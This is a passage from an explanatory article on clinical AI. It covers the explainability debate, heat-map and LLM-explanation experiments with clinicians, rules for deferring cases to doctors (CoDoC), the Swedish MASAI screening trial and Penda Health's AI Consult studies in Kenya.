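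Rudin therefore proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her position so that the deployer would have to show that no such model exists.

The opposing argument is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a system has proved accurate at the specific task, because rejecting a more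 accurate system that cannot be explained would mean more missed diagnoses.

In a 2021 viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden‐Rayner and Beam agree with Rudin that current methods of explaining black boxes are unreliable for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously validating black boxes, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, rather than abandoning them, and caution against making explainability a requirement. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues warn that explanations added afterwards give users a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding".

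In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma at lower risk than other patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Validation against past records would not have revealed this, because the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. If the model had been readable, a doctor would probably have noticed the strange rule about asthma immediately.

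Defenders of black boxes reply that the network accurately predicted deaths under usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for a different decision. They would require a test of the exact use. I agree, but someone has to think of the danger before designing the test, and a readable model makes that much easier. Rudin describes a similar case, in which a network responded to the word "portable" on X-rays, a label for the type of machine. Validation at another hospital would expose that shortcut only if the hospital used its machines differently.

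Rudin's position is weaker for images and free text, because no short list of rules can read a chest X-ray or a doctor's notes as well as current AI. She thinks developers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy, and in 2018 she had not come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared or approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already used black-box models. Rudin's proposed rule would allow these where no readable model performs as well, so the practical disagreement is largely about how often a good readable alternative exists. One often exists for a risk score based on ten blood tests, and a hospital should probably look for it first.

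Validation is also limited, because it gives an average error rate, while a doctor with one patient wants to know whether the advice for that patient is wrong. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit the criticisms of explanations and argue that they have a place. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together, a claim that experiments with clinicians can test.

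### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

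Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy, which was 73.0%. Six came with an AI prediction, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

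| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true benefit could be zero or moderate, but it is unlikely to cancel the harm.

The researchers had made the warning signs obvious. When the model relied on age, the heat map highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs. When it relied on body weight to predict heart failure, the map highlighted fat tissue, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. Perhaps some clinicians saw the bright patch over the bones and assumed the map was imprecise. Clinicians have to infer from the heat map that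 the model is using the patient's age.

The survey involved no real patients, and its participants were fairly young (median age 34). It also tested image models and heat maps, not LLMs. But later imaging research gives little reason to expect much more from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

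When a study reports a benefit, it matters which cases it used. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, a clinician who checks every explanation gets the same score as one who accepts all the advice without checking.

### Newer tests of written reasoning and citations

LLM explanations are easier to read than heat maps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

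The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group shown a single diagnosis. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found a benefit. The benefit was no longer significant when they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison used fewer cases and left out the ones where the format had changed GPT-4's answer.

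The cases where GPT-4 was wrong matter most for a doctor who has to catch errors. When both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% when shown a single diagnosis and 80.0% when shown the list of five. Step-by-step reasoning was therefore much safer than the list, but no better than a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it about as often with faulty reasoning (94.0%) as with sound reasoning (90.8%), which suggests they judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning behind it.

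Citations raise a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, an LLM system that answers dermatology questions with links to sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations. They rated whether each citation supported the answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

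| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Trusting a supporting citation was reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when an answer that seemed supported was wrong, about two-thirds of the physicians who had been right gave up their own answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

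### Which explanation reveals a wrong kidney value?

Suppose a patient takes metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, and when they work very poorly, it can build up and make the blood dangerously acidic. Doctors therefore stop the drug if a patient's eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, is below 30. This patient's latest eGFR was 82, which is fine, but someone typed 28 into the record. An AI reads the record and recommends stopping metformin. If the doctor agrees, the patient's blood sugar may rise needlessly.

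| Explanation | What the doctor sees | Can she detect the wrong value? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | "Stop metformin if eGFR is below 30. Recorded eGFR: 28." | She knows which number to check, but not that it is wrong |
| Feature attribution | A chart with kidney function as the largest factor | Only if the chart also gives the value and she doubts it |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph about the danger of metformin in severe kidney disease | Possibly, if it quotes the value and compares it with earlier results |
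| Cited guideline | A passage advising against metformin below 30 | No, because the passage is correct |
| Link to the laboratory's report | The original result, 82 | Yes, as soon as she opens it |

The first four explanations could all be faithful, and the medical reasoning behind them is sound, but the data contains an error. Even Rudin's preferred kind of model would give the wrong advice, although it would direct the doctor to the number that needs checking. The written paragraph could make the error harder to notice by turning "28" into "severe kidney disease", which looks like an established diagnosis rather than a possible typing error.

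The guideline is a particular risk because a doctor who opens it will find that it supports the recommendation, and that is when Chanda's physicians most often gave up a correct answer. "Cited evidence" therefore needs to include both a link to the medical literature, so the doctor can check the rule, and a link to the patient's original data, so she can check the facts. If the software provides only the literature, she can't find this error.

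She could also change the eGFR to 82 and run the AI again, much as Bolla and colleagues deleted concepts from exam questions. If the recommendation disappears, it depended on the kidney value. This test works even when she can't see how the AI reached its recommendation, but she still has to find out which value is true. Earlier results of 85, 84 and then 28, for example, would make her suspect the 28 without any explanation from the AI.

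### Understanding a system and verifying a recommendation

Understanding a system means knowing how it behaves across many patients, including which shortcuts it takes and where it fails. Developers and hospitals can study this with readable models, attribution methods and validation before anyone relies on the system. A busy doctor looking at one heat map would struggle to do this, as the clinicians in Jabbour's study did.

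To verify a recommendation, a doctor has to find out whether it is right for a particular patient. She can do this for metformin without knowing anything about the AI, because she knows the rule and can open the laboratory report. An engineer could understand every step of the model and still not know that the 28 was a typing error. The FDA takes a related approach when it asks whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

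Whether an explanation is enough to check the advice also depends on who reads it. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users rather than a property of the model. The link to the laboratory report would be enough for the doctor, but a patient who has never heard of eGFR might learn nothing from it.

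A doctor cannot check some recommendations against a source. If an AI warns that a patient who looks well will deteriorate tonight, she can examine him and repeat his blood tests, but normal results do not prove the warning wrong, and no explanation can show her what will happen. She has to rely on how often such warnings have been right for similar patients, and weigh the burden of watching him more closely until morning.

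## When should a system decide a case itself and when should it pass the case to a doctor?

A doctor who checks every recommendation may have little time left for anything else. A clinic could instead let the AI decide the cases it handles well and pass the others to a doctor, an arrangement known as deferral. The safety of deferral depends on how the system selects the cases that go to the doctor.

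### A rule for passing on a case

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right about a particular case, and *q* the probability that the doctor would be right about it. An error costs *C*, which includes the harm to the patient, and a review by the doctor costs *r*. If the AI decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the doctor decides, the clinic pays for the review and she may still be wrong, so the expected cost is *r* + (1 − *q*)*C*. The AI should therefore decide alone when

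(1 − *p*)*C* < *r* + (1 − *q*)*C*

which is the same as *p* > *q* − *r*/*C*.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1,000, a review counts as a loss of 5, and the doctor is right 95% of the time. The AI should then decide a case itself if its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.95 − 5/1,000 = 0.945. If that chance is 96%, the expected loss is 40 when the AI decides and 55 when the doctor does, so the AI should keep the case. If a specialist who is right 99% of the time is on duty instead, the threshold rises to 0.985. The AI should now pass on the same case, because the expected loss from asking the specialist is 15, while the expected loss from deciding itself is still 40.

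With these numbers, the doctor's accuracy matters much more than the time she spends on a review. Doubling *r* from 5 to 10 lowers the first threshold only from 0.945 to 0.94. But *r* also includes the harm to other patients who wait while she reviews this case. If that harm raises *r* to 50 in an overloaded clinic, the threshold falls to 0.90.

### Why the rule is hard to apply

The clinic doesn't know *p*, so it has to use the confidence that the AI reports. This is a good substitute if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in 96% of the cases where it reports 96% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Suppose an overconfident AI reports 96% but is right only 85% of the time. Under the rule, the AI keeps the case because the expected cost appears to be 40, but the true expected cost is 150, nearly three times that of asking the doctor.

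Good calibration isn't enough either. An AI that is right in 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

Calibration can also fail when the patients or equipment change. In a hospital with older patients, different scanners or rarer diseases, answers reported with 96% confidence may no longer be right 96% of the time. Errors in the record cause a similar problem. In the metformin example, an AI could be very confident that the drug should be stopped without accounting for the chance that somebody had mistyped the kidney value.

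The rule uses a single cost for all errors, but missing a cancer is usually far worse than recalling a healthy woman for more tests. Suppose a missed cancer costs 10,000, a false alarm costs 100 and a doctor's review costs 5. If the AI gives a 98% probability that a scan is clear, the expected cost of reporting it as clear is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. If it gives a 98% probability that a scan shows cancer, the expected cost of recalling the woman is only 0.02 × 100 = 2. The AI should recall her without a review, since even a perfect doctor could save only 2. The apparently clear scan should go to a doctor if the review would reduce the expected cost of error by more than 5.

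The doctor's accuracy also varies from case to case, and using her average can make deferral look much better than it is. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 cases and is right in 950. At the original costs, the total is 55,000. An AI then decides 600 easy cases, gets 98% of them right and passes on the other 400. If the doctor is right in 95% of those 400, the total falls to 34,000, a saving of 21,000. But cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If she is right in only 90% of them, the total is 54,000 and the saving is only 1,000. Her overall average then implies that she would have been right in 98.3% of the easy cases, so using the AI saves 600 reviews but adds about two errors.

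### Learning where the doctor is weak

Early methods for passing on cases ignored the doctor's accuracy. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between a model's accuracy and the number of cases it declines to decide. With this "reject option", declining carries a fixed penalty *c*, and the model answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. This assumes that whoever receives the case is always right, or at least equally reliable on every case. With a perfect doctor and the figures used above, the threshold would be 0.995.

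In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for passing on a case with the error that the next decision-maker would make, and called this learning to defer. They give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it passes these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. It should also pass on more cases of a disease that the doctor knows well.

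To train such a model, developers add up its errors on the cases it keeps and the doctor's errors on the cases it passes on, then adjust the model to reduce the total. Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers because data on real people's decisions were hard to obtain. One of the three was very accurate, another was strongly biased against a group, and the last was inconsistent. Learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent.

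Mozannar and Sontag trained the model and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. In training, the model gets credit for the correct diagnosis. On cases the human expert got right, it also gets credit for choosing "defer". Suppose that, among X-rays of a certain kind, 70% show pneumonia and the radiologist is right 90% of the time. An ideally trained model divides its output between "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer" in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, or about 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the radiologist gets the case. This is the rule from the start of this section with no penalty for reviews, though developers can add a penalty for each review.

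Training the model together with the rule for passing cases to an expert matters most when the model is too small, or has too few examples, to learn everything. If the expert already recognises the common cases, the model can focus on the ones she gets wrong, even if this makes it less accurate on its own. Mozannar and Sontag's tests included chest X-rays, but used artificial experts instead of radiologists.

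### CoDoC

A hospital usually can't retrain a diagnostic product it has bought, because regulators approve a fixed version and the manufacturer owns the model. Google researchers therefore built CoDoC, a separate program that decides when to rely on an existing AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC learns from past cases and never uses the medical image itself.

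1. The developers collect three facts about each past case: the AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease); the clinician's opinion; and the true answer, for example from a biopsy.
2. They fix the score above which the AI's output counts as "disease".
3. They sort the cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so. They draw a smooth curve of the AI's scores in each group, so that a few odd cases don't distort the result.
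4. They choose how to weigh sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, against specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears.
5. For every possible score, they calculate whether the AI or the clinician does better on that weighting. The scores at which the clinician does better form the deferral zone.
6. They try several degrees of smoothing on a separate set of cases and keep the best.
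7. When a new patient's score falls in the deferral zone, a clinician reads the image without the AI. Otherwise the AI's decision stands.

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) gives an example in which CoDoC passes a patient to a doctor when the AI's score is too high to clear them but too low to report disease. The AI's scores don't have to be calibrated. If CoDoC learns from past cases that a score of 0.9 is right only 70% of the time, it can pass those patients to a doctor too.

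The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each one and a third may settle disagreements. If CoDoC had decided some cases itself and passed the rest to this process, the system would have found as many cancers and recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48. The average number of readings by radiologists per woman would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7.

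Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them but did not improve on the two most accurate. To find out why, the researchers let CoDoC tune itself on the test cases, an advantage it wouldn't have in real use. Even then it gained almost nothing. The radiologists were so much less accurate than these two systems that no rule based on the AI's score could pick out a useful group of cases to pass to them. The radiologists might still notice other diseases that the tuberculosis software doesn't look for.

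In a further test, an AI was less accurate on women from an American screening centre whose patients it had not trained on. The researchers retuned CoDoC, but not the AI, with 8,783 local examinations. The combination then had a specificity 3.2 percentage points higher than the centre's radiologists, without losing sensitivity, and needed 55% fewer readings. So deferral can make up for some of an AI's weaknesses in a new place, but only after somebody has collected local cases with known outcomes. In the English data, researchers followed women for up to 39 months to establish who had cancer.

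All of these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research purely theoretical because no clinic used CoDoC on patients. The clinicians in the CoDoC data had also read ordinary lists of cases. A radiologist who receives only the cases an AI couldn't settle might work more carefully or tire sooner, so her accuracy in the old records could be a poor estimate of *q*.

Later researchers have applied the approach to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, while the AI was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that a radiologist had to assess by 74% to 92%.

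### The Swedish breast screening trial

Breast screening provides the largest real test of letting an AI decide how much human attention a case receives. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women have no cancer and radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could identify which examinations need only one reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the design.

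Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

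The AI also helped the radiologists read the examinations. They could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. Interval cancers took longer to count. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the interval cancer rates, and Lund University's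 *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
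| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a randomised trial in a working screening programme, radiologists with help from an AI system did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. This is strong evidence that, for most women, a second reader adds little when the first has this AI's help.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. The trial was designed to show that using AI would not raise their rate by 20% or more, and it showed this. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the data are also compatible with a small increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the 12% reduction as non-significant.

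AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would be a drawback of the new method. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the least aggressive pre-invasive type, which suggests that many of them were worth finding. The trial's outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer.

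In MASAI, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, so the trial does not show that an AI can clear women by itself. The AI also pointed the radiologists to suspicious areas, and the results can't separate the effect of this from the effect of allocating readers. All the reading took place at one Swedish hospital, on images from one make of machine, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

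Earlier figures give a rough idea of what the single reader contributes. According to Lång and colleagues, when the same version of Transpara was tested on past mammograms, it gave the top score to 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening had found, leaving 10% to 13% with lower scores. If this held for the 338 cancers in MASAI, automatically clearing every woman with a score of 1 to 9 would have missed about 34 to 44 of them. A programme could miss fewer by clearing only the lowest scores, but MASAI did not test that.

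A newer version of the software would also miss fewer cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on the same kind of task. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The update therefore improved the scores mainly for cancers that radiologists were already finding. Because scores can change between versions, a threshold chosen for one version needs another check when the manufacturer updates the model.

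Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening. Fully autonomous devices, which decide without any reader, need separate evidence.

### Can a language model tell when to pass on a case?

CoDoC and MASAI both used image software that produces a single score for a single question. An LLM produces text, so its developers first have to obtain a measure of confidence. They can ask the model to state a percentage, use the probabilities it assigns to different answers, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. They can use any of these numbers as *p* only after someone has compared it with the true outcomes of many cases.

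Agreement between a system's answers can be especially misleading. ChatGPT Health, for example, made the same mistake in most of its responses about the asthma attack. A clinic that treated consistent answers as a sign of confidence would have let the chatbot decide this case instead of passing it to a doctor.

In conversations, patients may also leave out important information, as the Oxford trial showed. An LLM could be perfectly calibrated for complete exam questions and still be overconfident about a patient who has not mentioned her stiff neck. Unlike CoDoC, it can ask her another question before it decides or defers. A fair test should therefore count the useful questions an LLM asks as well as the cases it passes on.

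Researchers are extending learning to defer in ways that would suit hospitals. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent methods that choose among several experts, control how much work each receives, and handle cases that an expert never labelled. It also cites a method for assigning questions to LLMs or other answerers when the answer is a passage in a given text. Medical cases are harder because the text may not contain the deciding fact.

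To learn whether an LLM defers well, researchers need the same three kinds of data that CoDoC uses: the model's confidence, a doctor's independent answer and the true outcome. The data must come from patients like those the LLM will be used for. Researchers should then compare the combined burden of errors and reviews with the burden of sending every case to the doctor. If they count only the errors on cases the LLM decides itself, a model that sends nearly every case to the doctor will score well even though it saves no time.

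Some cases should go to a doctor regardless of the model's reported confidence. For the lisinopril renewals, a fixed rule could send a doctor every renewal request from a patient with an abnormal potassium level, even if the LLM rated the renewal 99% likely to be safe.

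## How does decision support inside the medical record keep the clinician in charge?

Deferral lets an AI settle some cases without a doctor, but with most decision support the clinician decides every case. Software inside the medical record gives feedback on her decisions or prepares them for her. Whether she decides well depends partly on when the advice arrives and what happens if she ignores it.

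### From MYCIN to alert fatigue

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It contained several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. The doctor typed answers to a long series of questions, and MYCIN suggested the likely bacteria and a drug. She could also ask which rules had led to the suggestion. In a blinded comparison, outside specialists rated its prescriptions for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's own experts. Hospitals never adopted it for routine care, partly because a doctor had to stop work to type in the facts of the case.

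Later rule-based systems ran inside the software that doctors already used for prescribing. Their drug-interaction warnings appear without a request, so they reach a doctor who suspects nothing, but they also appear when nothing is wrong. Suppose she sees 40 warnings a day and only two matter. If she dismisses them all unread, she saves time and is right 38 times, but she misses the two that matter. From this habit, known as alert fatigue, designers learned that displaying a warning can have no effect on what a doctor does.

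Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has tried both rules and LLMs for decision support. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's first system, a set of decision trees for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. But the decision trees covered too few of the problems patients brought to the clinics.

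### Three ways to put an LLM into the record

Penda's first LLM tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice when the clinician clicked a button and chose whether she wanted comments on her notes, her management of the patient or the whole visit. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 replies, rated 85 good or outstanding and found none unsafe. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice. Advice on request can also miss errors, because clinicians who are confident in a wrong decision have no reason to ask for it.

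Decision support that runs in the background checks the record while the clinician works and interrupts her only when it finds a problem. She makes her own decision first, and it stands unless she changes it.

With the third pattern, the LLM writes a draft, such as a visit note, an order or a reply to a patient's message, and the clinician edits and signs it. This can save her the most work, but it also changes what happens when she is careless. In the lisinopril example, where a potassium level of 5.8 makes a routine renewal unsafe, the three patterns would work like this:

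| Pattern | What the clinician sees | If she pays no attention |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Nothing, unless she asks for a review | Her own renewal goes out |
| Background check | A warning about the potassium level after she enters the renewal | Her own renewal goes out |
| Draft to sign | A completed renewal that awaits her signature | If she signs it unread, the AI's renewal goes out |

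The first two patterns are at A1 on the clinical gradient, while a prepared order is at A2, where errors in the draft can remain after the clinician signs it.

### AI Consult, step by step

In January 2025, Penda rebuilt its tool, AI Consult, to run checks in the background. The tool's users are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. They see most of Penda's patients without a doctor.

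1. The clinical officer finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on to another. This triggers the check.
2. The software sends what she has entered so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It adds instructions that include Penda's own context, a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.
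3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and means that the check found no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell and means a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that she must view and acknowledge before she can continue.
5. After acknowledging a red alert, she can change her decision or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the software checks the record again.

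The patient sees none of this.

Penda had first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was awkward to take them back. The team also had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs warranted one, but early versions also interrupted clinicians over gaps in the patient's history that were normal for a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed that threshold.

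In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged the raised heart rate she had entered and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

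OpenAI describes AI Consult as keeping clinicians "fully in control". This is formally true, since even a red alert cannot block a prescription. In the first weeks, however, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues for whom the software ran without showing anything. Some of the alerts did not display reliably at first, but many clinicians were also not acting on them.

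Penda then coached its staff, recognised those who used the tool well and told each clinician how her rate of unresolved red alerts compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the silent group. Pressure from managers may therefore have reduced unresolved alerts more than the compulsory click did. That pressure also weakens clinicians' independence, because a clinician who correctly overrules a bad alert gets a worse score. One complained that she got red alerts for prescribing injections, even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

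A green tick can also mislead, because a clinician who takes it as approval would be wrong about a third of the time. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with green, compared with 54% that ended with yellow and 68% that ended with a red alert about treatment, so the colours do carry information.

### Fewer errors in the notes

These ratings come from Penda's first large study of the tool, which compared nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

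In the main period, after the first month of practice, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests than clinicians without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. This implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%, so nearly half of visits still had one. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

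Random assignment and blinded ratings strengthen the study. But the physicians judged only the written records, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

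### No clear change in what happened to patients

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes directly in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigned clinicians rather than individual patients to each group. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Of the 103 clinical officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda free computing and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

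The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for the clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This reverses the direction of the unadjusted result, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose AI reduces failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.5% at another. If the AI group has 800 patients at the first clinic and 200 at the second, 25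 of its 1,000 patients fail. If the control group has 200 at the first and 800 at the second, only 16 fail, even though AI helped at both clinics.

Michigan Public's article reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but the decrease was in the adjusted odds of failure, even though the number of failures was slightly higher with AI. The confidence interval includes both a useful benefit and a small harm.

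The notes, by contrast, clearly improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis, 1.68 for completeness and 1.71 for the treatment plan.

### How both results can be true

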